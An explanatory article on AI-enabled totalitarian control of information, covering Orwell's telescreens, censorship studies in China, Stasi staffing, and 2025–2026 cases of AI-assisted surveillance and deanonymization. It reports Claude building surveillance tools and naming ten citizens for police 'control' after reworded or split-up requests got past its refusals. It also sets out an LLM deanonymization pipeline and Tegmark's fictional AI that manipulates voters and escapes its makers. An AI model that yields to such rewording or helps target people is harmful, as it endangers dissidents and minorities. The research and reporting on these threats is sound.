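# Totalitarian control of information with AI: surveillance, censorship, falsified records and propaganda

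## What is the scenario, and where does it come from?

Totalitarian control of information with AI is a scenario in which AI systems determine what a population can know, say and remember. The systems might serve a government or a small group of people, or they might act on their own. Most discussions of the scenario go back to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a 1949 novel about a state that watches its citizens through their television sets and rewrites old newspapers whenever its policy changes. No government has built the whole system with AI, though governments already use several parts of it.

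Totalitarianism is rule that seeks to control the whole of life, including belief, and not only to stay in power. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar distinction in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He wrote that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed over 100 million civilians, but needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power. In his view, the rest served to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. Caplan used a checklist from the historian Richard Pipes: an all-embracing official ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of communications and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. By this standard, he considered China under Deng Xiaoping, who came to power after Mao's death, a dictatorship but no longer totalitarian.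 A government can censor and spy on a very large scale without any plan to remake its people, and researchers who study such a government learn more about the tools of control than about the totalitarian aim.

Information control means deciding what a population can say, learn and remember, by watching people, censoring information, falsifying records and spreading propaganda. The controller is whoever directs this, and can be a state, a small group, or several AI systems acting together.

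### The apparatus in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*

In George Orwell's novel Nineteen Eighty-Four, the telescreen is a metal plaque in the wall that both receives and transmits. It picks up any sound above a very low whisper, and Winston Smith, the main character, can turn his down but not off. The Thought Police can connect to any set, and nobody knows how often they do, so Winston lives as though they hear every sound he makes. Because everyone knows they might be overheard, the police don't have to listen to everyone.

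Smith is a clerk in the Records Department of the Ministry of Truth, which supplies his country, Oceania, with news, textbooks, films and novels. He receives written instructions to "rectify" back issues of *The Times*, which refer only to errors and misquotations, never to forgery. One morning he rewrites a speech in which Big Brother, the leader, predicted an enemy offensive in North Africa. The enemy attacked in South India instead, so Smith changes the prediction to match. The department then reprints the issue under its original date and destroys the first version. Waste paper goes into slots in the wall, nicknamed memory holes, which lead to furnaces. The same morning, Smith invents a dead war hero, Comrade Ogilvy, to fill the space left by an official whom the Party has made disappear.

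Orwell uses a forbidden book that Smith reads to explain why the Party falsifies records. One reason is that people will put up with more if they cannot compare their lives with the past or with life abroad. The more important reason is that the Party must appear never to have been wrong. If Oceania changes enemies, the records must show that the new enemy was always the enemy, because admitting a change of policy would show weakness.

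Newspeak, the official language, is designed to limit thought itself. The Party shrinks its vocabulary every year, replacing "bad" with "ungood" and leaving other words only their harmless senses. A speaker of finished Newspeak could say that all men are equal, but the sentence would mean that they are all the same size, which is plainly false. He could also call Big Brother "ungood", but he would lack the words to argue the point. Newspeak is the most speculative part of the system of control, and even in the novel, the Party's linguists do not expect to complete the changeover until 2050.

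None of these methods would achieve much alone. A rewritten newspaper convinces nobody who still has the old one, so the largest section of the Records Department exists only to track down and collect superseded copies. People can still remember what those copies said, but surveillance protects the lie by keeping those who doubt it from finding one another. One day the government cuts the chocolate ration to twenty grammes, and the next day the telescreen reports demonstrations thanking Big Brother for raising it to twenty. Smith remembers the cut, but he cannot ask the others in the crowded canteen whether they do too, because one of them might denounce him, and he ends up wondering whether he is the only one who remembers.

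Orwell thought the Party would need more than falsified records and police. The forbidden book in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* calls making the records agree "merely a mechanical act". The Party must also train its members to remember events in the approved form and then to forget that they have adjusted anything, a skill Orwell called doublethink. A machine that can easily rewrite an archive automates the mechanical act but may do nothing to instil doublethink.

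Orwell extrapolated from things he had seen. An account by the Portuguese organisation Mais Liberdade traces the novel's falsified past to a 1942 essay, in which he recalled newspaper reports from the Spanish Civil War that were entirely made up. He saw the same practice in Soviet Russia and Nazi Germany, and he already feared a ruling clique that would control the past as well as the future.

The state in the novel constantly watches Party members but leaves the "proles", about 85 per cent of the population, largely unwatched. The Party doesn't care what the proles think. It feeds them sport, crime and astrology, and eliminates only the most gifted among them. Even so, controlling information takes many people. Smith's hall holds about fifty clerks and is one small sub-section of the department, and as many as a dozen people may be drafting rival versions of the speech he is rewriting. The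 Ministry has machines that write novels and a "versificator" that composes sentimental songs, but people still do the watching and the forging. If software could do both, a controller would have much less reason to leave the 85 per cent alone. This is probably the clearest reason to think that AI changes the scenario itself and not just the technology in it.

### The scenario with AI in it

Writing in 2008, Caplan doubted that telescreens would add much to a regime's power. He thought better surveillance would make it easier to root out dissent, but the Soviet Union after Stalin had kept a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. In his view, the danger to such a regime came from secret sceptics inside the party, senior officials who saw that people abroad were richer and happier and lost faith. He therefore worried about technologies that might expose or prevent private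 doubt, such as brain scans and genetic screening, and above all about a world government, which would leave officials no other society to compare with their own. The controller in his scenario is a ruling party, national or global. AI appears only in a footnote, where he answers a suggestion from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-edited the book, that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one nation or bloc subjugate the rest. Caplan found this implausible because he expected modern communications to break the leader's monopoly on the technology too soon. His chapter adds to Orwell's account a particular audience for information control, the people who will one day run the regime.

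In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines a media company, rather than a police state, controlling information. In the book's opening story, which Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*, a secretive team called the Omegas builds an AI system named Prometheus and uses it to make cheap, excellent animated series. With the profits they launch free news channels that carry no advertising and deliberately lose money. The channels first build trust by exposing real scandals and covering local news better than anyone else. In a divided country the Omegas run a separate channel for each political camp, under owners who seem unconnected. Where a government censors, they comply and keep to a private motto: "The truth, nothing but the truth, but maybe not the whole truth." After about two years they turn to persuasion. They release documentaries that soften old hatreds, and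 online courses in which each video shifts a viewer's opinion a little and leads on to the next. Parties with the Omegas' programme win election after election, and an alliance of their companies becomes something close to a world government.

In Tegmark's story, hardly anyone is afraid, and most voters tell pollsters that life is improving. The society would meet few of the criteria on Pipes's checklist, but it still meets Orwell's condition that rival sources be eliminated. Competing networks cannot make a profit against a better, free product, so they go bankrupt or sell out to consortia that the Omegas secretly own. The story suggests that a controller could reach a near-monopoly of trusted information without banning anything, provided it had enough money and nobody knew who it was. But the story assumes an AI system far beyond human ability at nearly everything, so it is not evidence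 that a company could do this with an ordinary one.

Tegmark began with the small group, then described totalitarian states that could grow out of the Omegas' victory. In these states, an automated system enforces the rulers' orders through security bracelets. He pointed out that an automated force would carry out an order to kill every member of some group, which human police might refuse to do. He then dropped the assumption that people stay in charge and considered how Prometheus might escape the team and pursue its goals directly. Later in the book he listed a range of long-run outcomes. In the one he named "1984", people run the surveillance state and use it to ban certain AI research so that nobody builds a superintelligence. Caplan had similarly warned that exaggerated fear of catastrophe could be used to justify a government nobody can escape.

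The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that the important change is in who can process information. Twentieth-century dictatorships gathered reports from everywhere in one centre, where officials could not read them all, let alone draw sound conclusions from them. AI systems can, and they may work better the more data a single centre holds, so an old weakness of central control could become a strength. Harari also argues that AI differs from the printing press and the radio because it can make decisions and produce ideas without a person behind each one. In his scenario, a state is in control at first, but its position is not secure, because a ruler who relies on an AI system to understand the world becomes the only person the system would need to manipulate.

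80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that might do the most good, wrote *Risks of stable totalitarianism* to assess how much attention the danger deserves. In its account, a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, come to dominate all or much of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely. Control of information is a modest part of the argument, listed alongside surveillance, autonomous weapons and lie detection. The article's own contribution concerns succession. A dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army and the surveillance network and direct it to keep pursuing his aims after his death. 80,000 Hours put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent.

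The scheme's weak points depend on who controls it. A state needs many clerks, censors and police, any of whom may leak, refuse or lose faith, and AI appeals to it largely because it reduces the number needed. A small group needs few accomplices but has to stay hidden until it is too strong to stop. Tegmark imagined federal agents raiding the Omegas and seizing the technology. AI systems acting for themselves would not need anyone's loyalty, but they would first have to get free of the people who run them, and it is an open question whether separate systems could co-ordinate. Nearly everything researchers have measured so far concerns states.

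### Why language models matter here

The older texts predate today's chatbots, which are built on large language models. A large language model is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in language. Its developer collects an enormous amount of text, called the training data, and has the program repeatedly guess which fragment of a word comes next. After each batch of guesses, an automatic procedure adjusts the billions of numbers inside the program so that later guesses are slightly better. The program's answers come from this process rather than from a person typing them in, so they depend on what the training data contains and how often it is repeated. A claim that appears on a million pages will generally influence the answers more than one that appears on ten. In a second stage, called tuning, the developer trains the program further on sample answers and on ratings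 of its replies, which teaches it to hold a conversation, favor some kinds of answer and decline certain requests. A declined request is called a refusal, whatever the reason for it. The company that runs the finished model can also place standing instructions ahead of every user's question, or filter the reply.

A controller could intervene at any of these stages, and the user would see only the answer. A library holds books that contradict one another and a search engine lists pages from many publishers, but a model gives each person a single, newly worded reply. When a billion people take their questions to a handful of such systems, whoever can change one of them can change what many people read that same day. The controller doesn't have to hunt down old copies, because yesterday's answer survives only in the company's logs and wherever a user saved it. Like the telescreen, these systems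 also send information back, since the operator can see what each person asks. This control is limited because tuning is imprecise, rival models answer differently, and some models are free to download and run in private. A slanted answer is hardest to detect where people have nowhere else to check it, which is why the Records Department burned the originals.

People now call almost anything they dislike about AI "Orwellian". Civil-liberties campaigners on the left use the word for police facial-recognition cameras, and conservatives use it for chatbots whose answers they find slanted towards progressive views. Even *Why Orwell would hate AI*, the newsletter in which 80,000 Hours summarises its article, mentions Orwell only in the title, as shorthand for dictatorship. Such complaints may be fair, but a biased answer or an intrusive camera is far from the scenario. A chatbot's refusal to answer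 a question becomes part of the scenario when whoever controls the chatbot has also closed or bought up the other places where a person could ask.

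## How did governments control information before AI, and what limited them?

A ruler whom most people dislike can stay in power for decades if nobody wants to be the first to say so. Protesting is dangerous alone but fairly safe in a crowd of a hundred thousand, so whether people protest depends heavily on how many others they expect to join them. Governments therefore try to control what people know about one another as well as about the government.

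### Why the first protester matters

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) modeled riots by giving each person a threshold, the number of others they would have to see join before joining too. At that point, the person thinks the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. The drawbacks shrink as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter.

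Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, which is the number of rioters they must see before they join in. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, then the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then replaced only the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters, so nobody joins.

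Let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the number who have joined by time t. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the crowd stops growing when r = F(r). In the first crowd F(1) is 2, so the riot spreads past the first person, but in the second F(1) is 1, so the riot stops with one person.

Granovetter was not writing about censorship, but his model shows how a censor can prevent a protest without changing anybody's mind. In his first crowd, all 100 people would riot. If a censor hides the person who breaks the window, the person with threshold 1 sees nobody rioting and does nothing, and so does everyone after him. Only one person riots, just as when Granovetter changed a threshold, but here all 100 people have kept the opinions they started with.

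Real censors have a harder job than this, because in a large population many people share each low threshold. If fifty people are willing to go first, hiding one of them does not stop the others. The censor has to hide most of them before the next group notices. Granovetter's model is also very simple. It takes people's preferences as given and does not account for anyone leaving the square early or being arrested.

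In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explained why thresholds under a dictatorship are so hard to see. He separated a person's private preference, which the person would express in a secret ballot, from the preference they show in public. Preference falsification is hiding one's real opinion in public because of how other people would react to it. In Kuran's model, a person with private preference x picks the public position y that maximizes R(y) + N(y|x). R is reputation, the rewards and punishments that come from other people, and it improves as more people take the same side. N is integrity, which suffers when the person professes something they don't believe. The person ignores the effect on the country, since one person's declaration makes almost no difference to it. As the opposition seems to grow, joining it becomes safer, and the people who hate the regime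 most switch first because pretending harms their integrity most.

A government can therefore look solid until shortly before it falls. Kuran's main case was Iran. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. As late as December 1978, aides to Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April. The Shah fled in January. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) applied the theory to the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, where Kuran thought people had misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising. Czechoslovakia's government conducted opinion polls, but it reminded the pollsters in every issue of its bulletin that the contents were "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Published polls would have shown people how many others agreed with them.

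Kuran's evidence is all retrospective, and his theory can't be used to identify in advance which governments are vulnerable to sudden collapse. He accepted this and predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise everyone.

### What Chinese censors removed

If rulers mainly fear co-ordination, their censors should care less about criticism than about organised action. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, tested this on Chinese social media. They examined whether censors removed criticism of the state or posts with collective-action potential. Collective-action potential is the degree to which a message could help people organise, regardless of how critical it is.

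Gary King and two other political scientists built software that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, usually before censors could remove them, then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of some 127,000. Censors removed about 13 per cent of posts overall, mostly within a day. The researchers also found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and traced each to an event. They counted an event as having collective-action potential if it involved a protest or crowd offline, concerned someone who had organised one before, or touched on the kind of nationalism that had led to protests in the past.

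During bursts about such events, the share of posts that censors removed was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. It did not rise during bursts about government policy or ordinary news. Whether a post attacked or defended the government made no measurable difference. Censors removed about 80 per cent of both critical and supportive posts about three events: the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia, and bombings in Fuzhou over demolished housing. They removed about 10 per cent of both kinds of post about the one-child policy, corruption and food prices.

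Chinese censors left up a post that called the government of Yulin shameless and accused all its officials of keeping mistresses, but they deleted one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the state's compensation payments. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, they also heavily censored a false rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with the state, but it had sent crowds out to buy salt. Pornography and criticism of the censors were exceptions to the pattern, and both were removed at a consistently high rate.

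This method could not detect posts that a website had blocked before publication, so King, Pan and Roberts ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014). They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts written by hand, randomly assigning events and political slant to accounts. Censors were about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to suppress a post if it concerned a collective-action event, and again the slant hardly mattered.

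King and colleagues also set up their own forum inside China, closed to the public, and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it. They learned that websites could choose from a wide range of filters, most of which matched keywords. In the experiment, 66 of the 100 sites held back at least some posts for review, and 63 per cent of those posts never appeared. The filters were poor at finding posts about collective action. They even held slightly more posts that favoured the government than posts that opposed it, because both kinds contain the same political words. Human censors then corrected the mistakes.

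Both studies are more than a decade old, and neither measured arrests, threats or the self-censorship they cause. They are still strong evidence that a government can run an enormous censorship programme and leave up a great deal of online abuse of its officials. The government may even benefit from the abuse. King and colleagues pointed out that it can show the central government which local officials are corrupt or incompetent, so that they can be replaced before anyone protests. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found traces of the same priorities in what Chinese language models refuse to do.

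### Fear, friction and flooding

Deleting posts is only one way to control information. Margaret Roberts, one of the three political scientists, later divided the methods into fear, friction and flooding.

Governments used fear by punishing people for what they said or read, so that others would keep quiet. Chinese police arrested Ai Weiwei in 2011 on a charge of tax evasion, but King and colleagues thought the likelier reason was that he had either called on his followers to imitate the Arab Spring or organised volunteers to collect the names of children killed in the Sichuan earthquake. Fear can also work without an arrest. According to the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv, which keeps the files of East Germany's secret police, the Stasi made people feel that it was everywhere and all-powerful.

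Friction means making information slower or harder to get. The Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, blocks Facebook, and most people used a Chinese substitute such as RenRen. Anyone determined enough can usually get round such barriers. Chinese internet users evaded one keyword filter by writing "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like the word for the official policy of "harmony". But Liu and colleagues, citing Roberts's work, note that a small inconvenience is enough to put off many users.

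Flooding means burying unwelcome information under other material. The best-known example is China's "50 cent party", people who post online comments for the government. King and colleagues cited estimates of 250,000 to 300,000 members.

In Granovetter's model, fear would raise the number of rioters each person needs to see before joining in, friction would make the first rioter harder to see, and flooding would draw people's attention away from him. Friction and flooding have an advantage for the censor because people who never notice the control have no reason to resent it, whereas people who know that the police have taken a neighbour away can see that the government is using force.

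### What held them back

The most obvious limit was labour. On 31 October 1989 the Stasi had 91,015 full-time staff, according to Jens Gieseke's history of its workforce in the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*. That was one employee for every 180 of East Germany's roughly 16.4 million inhabitants. Only about half the staff did operational work, even on a broad definition. In the 1980s, 22 per cent were guards and nearly 7 per cent did clerical typing.

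The Stasi also had informants, who needed officers to run them. The department that watched churches, artists and what the Stasi called the "political underground" had 461 staff at its headquarters in the autumn of 1989. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection, more than 200 of them handled the department's informants, who numbered just over 1,500, or about seven per officer. A secret police force would have needed roughly twice as many officers to listen to twice as many people this way.

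The Stasi's workforce more than doubled between 1968 and 1982, during a period of détente, but then money ran short. In January 1983 Erich Mielke, the minister in charge, ordered his departments to stop adding staff. He cited the state of the economy, the small number of young people coming of age, and the security risk of having a large staff. The workforce still kept growing until 1987.

China censored a far larger population with fewer staff per person. In *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship*, a talk on the research, King (2014) put the number of censors at about 200,000, roughly one for every 7,000 inhabitants. The comparison is loose, because reading public posts is much less work than following people, opening their letters and listening to their telephone calls. The Chinese government also passed much of the cost to internet companies, some of which employed as many as 1,000 censors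 each.

These people all had their own interests. Superiors judged Chinese officials partly on how much protest occurred in their area, so officials had a reason to play it down. King and colleagues found that local websites were much more likely than national ones to censor the salt rumour. On one local site, censors removed every post supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner whom the central government backed. King and colleagues attributed this to his record of organising people, but whatever the motive, local censors were deleting the kind of information that the central government might have wanted. Employees of government-run sites could lose their jobs for missing a dangerous post, and those sites held far more posts for review than private ones.

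A ruler who frightens his officials as well as his subjects faces what the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so he cannot know how much support he has or which of his supporters are sincere. Preference falsification deceives rulers as well as the public, and Kuran collected several examples. Louis XVI regarded the French middle class as his strongest base of support shortly before it led the revolution against him. Two days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the Tsarina dismissed a general strike in the capital as "a hooligan movement" and thought that very cold weather would have kept the strikers at home. In June 1978 the Shah still believed that the demonstrators were a fanatical fringe. Two of these three regimes had a large secret police to collect information.

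The people doing the watching can also change sides. In Kuran's model, some people's public support counts for more than others', so a lieutenant in the capital matters more than a peasant in a remote village. The lieutenant also has a private opinion and a threshold for joining the opposition. Before February 1917, most observers thought a Russian revolution was impossible without the army, which they believed was loyal. Soldiers of the Petrograd garrison then joined the crowds. The Stasi had more than 91,000 employees at the end of October 1989, but demonstrators occupied its Berlin headquarters eleven weeks later, on 15 January 1990.

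AI might remove or weaken these limits in several ways:

- Software could do the listening and reading, so that the number of people under close watch no longer depended on the number of officers.
- Filters that understand meaning could replace keyword lists. In 2013 King and colleagues judged that no known program came close to the accuracy of China's human censors.
- If AI can digest everything a single centre collects, as Harari expects, the centre would depend less on officials who have something to hide.
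- A ruler could try to infer people's real opinions from their behaviour. This is the least certain item, since people who know that software is studying their behaviour may start to falsify that as well.
- With a smaller staff, fewer people could desert, though somebody would still have to run the machines.

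## How much more can a state watch with AI?

Before a government can punish someone for a private remark, it has to obtain the remark, find out who made it, read it, decide that the person deserves attention, and send someone to their home. AI has made reading so cheap that even a fairly poor state could have software read everything its citizens write. It has also made it easier to identify the people behind anonymous accounts. The other steps have changed less, because governments still need access to the data and officers to visit people.

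Much of the recent evidence comes from two investigations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers surveillance operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, found among its own customers and shut down between January and July 2026. Anthropic could see what these customers asked for, but often not how they used the results, and it had to judge for itself who they were. In *The party's AI*, written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) studied Chinese policing, courts and prisons, largely through state media and procurement documents. They warned that Chinese officials and their suppliers have a motive to exaggerate what the technology can do, so some of the claimed capabilities may still be marketing.

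### Collecting the data

According to Anthropic, one consultant with a Claude subscription did the work of an engineering department in building Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. It takes in call records, text messages and voice calls from all three national mobile operators, which together have roughly 25 million SIM cards. It can recognise a speaker who has changed SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer secret meetings. A language model inside the platform writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters.

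Malian law requires a court order before the authorities can obtain some of these records. A judge can refuse the order, and a phone company's lawyer can ask to see it. The dossier component of Lakana 360 once had a warrant check, but in the later design the check is off by default, and the people it was meant to restrain control the setting. The system also keeps its records indefinitely.

Claude saved the intelligence service from having to hire a team of programmers, but it did not give the service access to the phone networks. That access requires the operators' co-operation or a tap on their equipment.

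China's cameras mostly predate language models. Outside estimates put their number in the hundreds of millions, and the image-recognition software that made them useful to the police was in wide use by the early 2020s. In Pudong, a district of Shanghai, an operations centre called the City Brain was using at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. A 2023 tender for one town in the district specified software that would monitor crowds in real time and trigger alarms, which could be passed up to the City Brain. In Granovetter's model of riots, such an alarm might bring the police while most of the crowd was still waiting to see whether anyone else would join.

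Ryan and colleagues pointed out that recognising a face is easier than getting the information to the right department in time to use it. Chinese police hope language models will help with this. Hangzhou added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to its City Brain in February 2025, and many local police bureaus announced something similar that year. Ryan and colleagues thought these uses were still at an early stage.

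Democratic governments can sometimes buy data that they would need a warrant to demand. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. But federal agencies have bought location data, much of it gathered by phone apps, from commercial brokers without a warrant. A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence reported in 2022 that the data on sale covered nearly everyone and included kinds of information that agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person. Agencies used to need many analysts to search so much data, which limited what they could do with it. AI weakens that limit without any change in the law. The use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans became one of the issues in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

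### Finding out who someone is

Brokers often sell location data without names, but leaving out the names protects people very little. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that four times and places are enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a set of mobile phone records. A face can also identify a person. Since 2025, US immigration officers have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people they stop and search government photographs for a match.

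A state that makes people register their SIM cards, or keeps a national register of faces and fingerprints, can often identify someone by looking them up. Lakana 360 matches people against Mali's biometric civil registry. Accounts on foreign platforms are harder to link to a person, since the platform may refuse to name its users. In Iran, a security unit in Qom province used Claude to build a Firefox extension that harvested users' identities in bulk from major social networks. The extension was disguised as a tool for looking up prayer times. The unit also built a fake login page for national ID numbers and a program that matched phone numbers to people.

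The Qom unit and a second Iranian unit both fed a central case-management system called Arman. Each file listed a person's national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action". Anthropic reported that Claude refused explicit requests for profiling but complied with many requests to write the surveillance software. A request for a browser extension looks much like ordinary programming, especially when the customer splits it into small pieces.

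Language models can also identify people from what they write. Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67 per cent). When it offered a name, it was right 90 per cent of the time, and each search cost $1 to $4.

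For larger numbers of people they built a cheaper procedure:

1. A model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers and finds the accounts whose numbers are closest.
3. A stronger model compares the likeliest candidates in detail.
4. The system scores its confidence in the best match, and gives no answer if the score is too low.

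Lermen and colleagues started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Their system found 55 per cent of the accounts, again with nine in ten of its answers correct. An older statistical method, first used to identify people from their Netflix film ratings, found 0.1 per cent. The system's success rate fell slowly as the pool grew, from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent with about 89,000. By extending that trend, the researchers estimated that it would find about 27 per cent among 100 million candidates, a pool far larger than any they tested.

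The method works much better on people who reveal more about themselves. In a test using only Reddit users' comments about films, it linked 3 per cent of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments, and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested newer models on 822 invented interviews, each based on public information about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own name. The five best set-ups each identified 47 to 48 per cent of these people. For six of the set-ups, 89 to 97 per cent of high-confidence guesses were correct, so an investigator could automatically discard the less confident ones. Replacing names and places with blanks gave little protection. In a sample of people the models could identify, 85 per cent were still identified by at least one model.

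Both studies used people who had been unusually open about themselves, and Lermen and colleagues accepted that their profiles were easier to identify than most. Wen and Li also tried to identify the people in 1,250 real anonymised interviews about work, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. The true figure may be higher, since nobody has a list of the right answers to check against. Even 3.4 per cent would be useful to a secret police force. If that rate held for a million anonymous accounts, the police would get roughly 34,000 names for no more than $4 million, at $1 to $4 a search.

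An AI model can identify someone even when its user doesn't ask for a name. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports a test in which AI agents had an innocent task to do, and Claude 4.5 still linked scattered clues to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. An analyst could therefore learn who wrote something while asking only for a summary of it.

### Reading everything

Anthropic described a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit that had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used the AI assistant Claude to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Claude translated sources from several languages and filled in templates with each person's China-related activities, scandals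 and *zhuashou*, or "handles", meaning anything the state could use as leverage. Anthropic's figures measure how many investigations the office produced, but not their quality.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient, and had not fundamentally changed whom governments target (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*). But if surveillance becomes cheap enough, a state may be able to watch people who were previously not worth an officer's time.

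A rough calculation shows how far it has fallen. Take a country of 50 million people, and suppose the state has 13,000 tokens of messages a day for each of them. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads, and 13,000 of them make roughly 10,000 words, far more than most people type in a day. The total is:

50,000,000 × 13,000 = 6.5 × 10¹¹ tokens a day

At 10 cents per million tokens, a model could read all of this for about $65,000 a day, or $24 million a year. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 nano, its smallest GPT-5 model, in August 2025, it charged half that price for input, which would reduce the bill to about $12 million a year. Prices for models of similar ability have fallen since. Writing a 50-token note about every person would add about $1,000 a day. The full-sized GPT-5 cost 25 times as much as nano, but many governments could afford even that bill of about $300 million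 a year.

At the Stasi's ratio of one employee to 180 inhabitants, a country of this size would need about 278,000 staff, and the $12 million would pay each of them $43 a year. This comparison overstates the software's advantage, since most Stasi employees did things other than read. But a person who reads 250 words a minute needs 40 minutes for 10,000 words, and so could cover only 12 people in an eight-hour day. Reading everyone's messages would take more than four million full-time readers, far more than the Stasi's ratio would provide.

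The calculation assumes that the state already has the messages. If an app encrypts them from one phone to the other, a model can't read what the state intercepts on the network, and the state has to get into the phone or computer instead. One Iranian operator used Claude to build spyware that recorded what people typed while they were using the desktop version of the messaging app Telegram. The state has to get such spyware onto each victim's computer, which is much harder than monitoring another million people on a network it already taps.

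Storage is a smaller problem, because a day's text would come to about 2.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk, though recordings of calls and video would take much more. People planning a protest over several weeks may write nothing alarming on any one day, so a model might need to re-read older messages to detect the plan. Re-reading the past month every day would cost about 30 times as much as reading each day's text once.

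The calculation also leaves out mistakes and what the police do next. Models misread jokes, quotations and slang, and the harm from these errors depends partly on how rare real opponents are. If the software flagged one person in a thousand each day, officers would receive 50,000 files. At an hour per file, checking them would occupy more than 6,000 officers before they made any visits.

### Minority languages and the Ethnic Unity Law

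A state can use AI to monitor messages only in languages the AI handles well. Ryan and colleagues reported that DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models were too weak in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean to monitor those languages well. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, too few to give companies much reason to build expensive models for them, so the government has paid for the work. A national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing models in all four languages. Its stated goal is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would follow topics, measure sentiment and give early warning across text, pictures and video. The laboratory also wants to use the technology on speakers of these languages in neighbouring countries. In 2025, companies that censor online content were still advertising for people who could read Uyghur and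 Tibetan.

China has a new law to enforce in these languages, the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Beijing says the law is meant to build a sense of "national community" (Wei, 2026, *Why China's ethnic unity law marks a shift towards assimilation*), while the EU and the United States have criticised it. Schools must teach in Mandarin, and parents may not instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. The law also claims to cover people outside China, including foreigners.

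*AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argued that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce a law as broad as the Ethnic Unity Law. Article 31 includes a duty to delete and report forbidden content, and Article 52 requires local governments to strengthen their early warning of risks in ethnic affairs. But Lopez and Ottinger thought AI was not yet good enough to enforce the law. Their evidence was that models would still write hate speech on request in languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian. This shows that developers had not trained the models to refuse in those languages, but it is weaker evidence about police software, which has to recognise forbidden speech and need not refuse to write it.

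Even better models would miss some violations of the ethnic unity law. If a mother tells her children about their people's history at dinner, a model has no text to read unless a phone picks up the conversation. The law relies on people here, making social institutions responsible for policing cultural expression and penalising parents who teach unapproved ethnic history, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ethnic unity law enforces mandatory assimilation*. In practice, the state may depend on teachers and neighbours to report what they hear, much as the Stasi depended on informants.

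### Deciding whom to watch

AI can turn a large body of text into a short list of names. One of the two Iranian units analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. In China, a police academy student asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after the student reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". It sorted them by the action police should take, such as stopping them from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for questioning or watching their movements.

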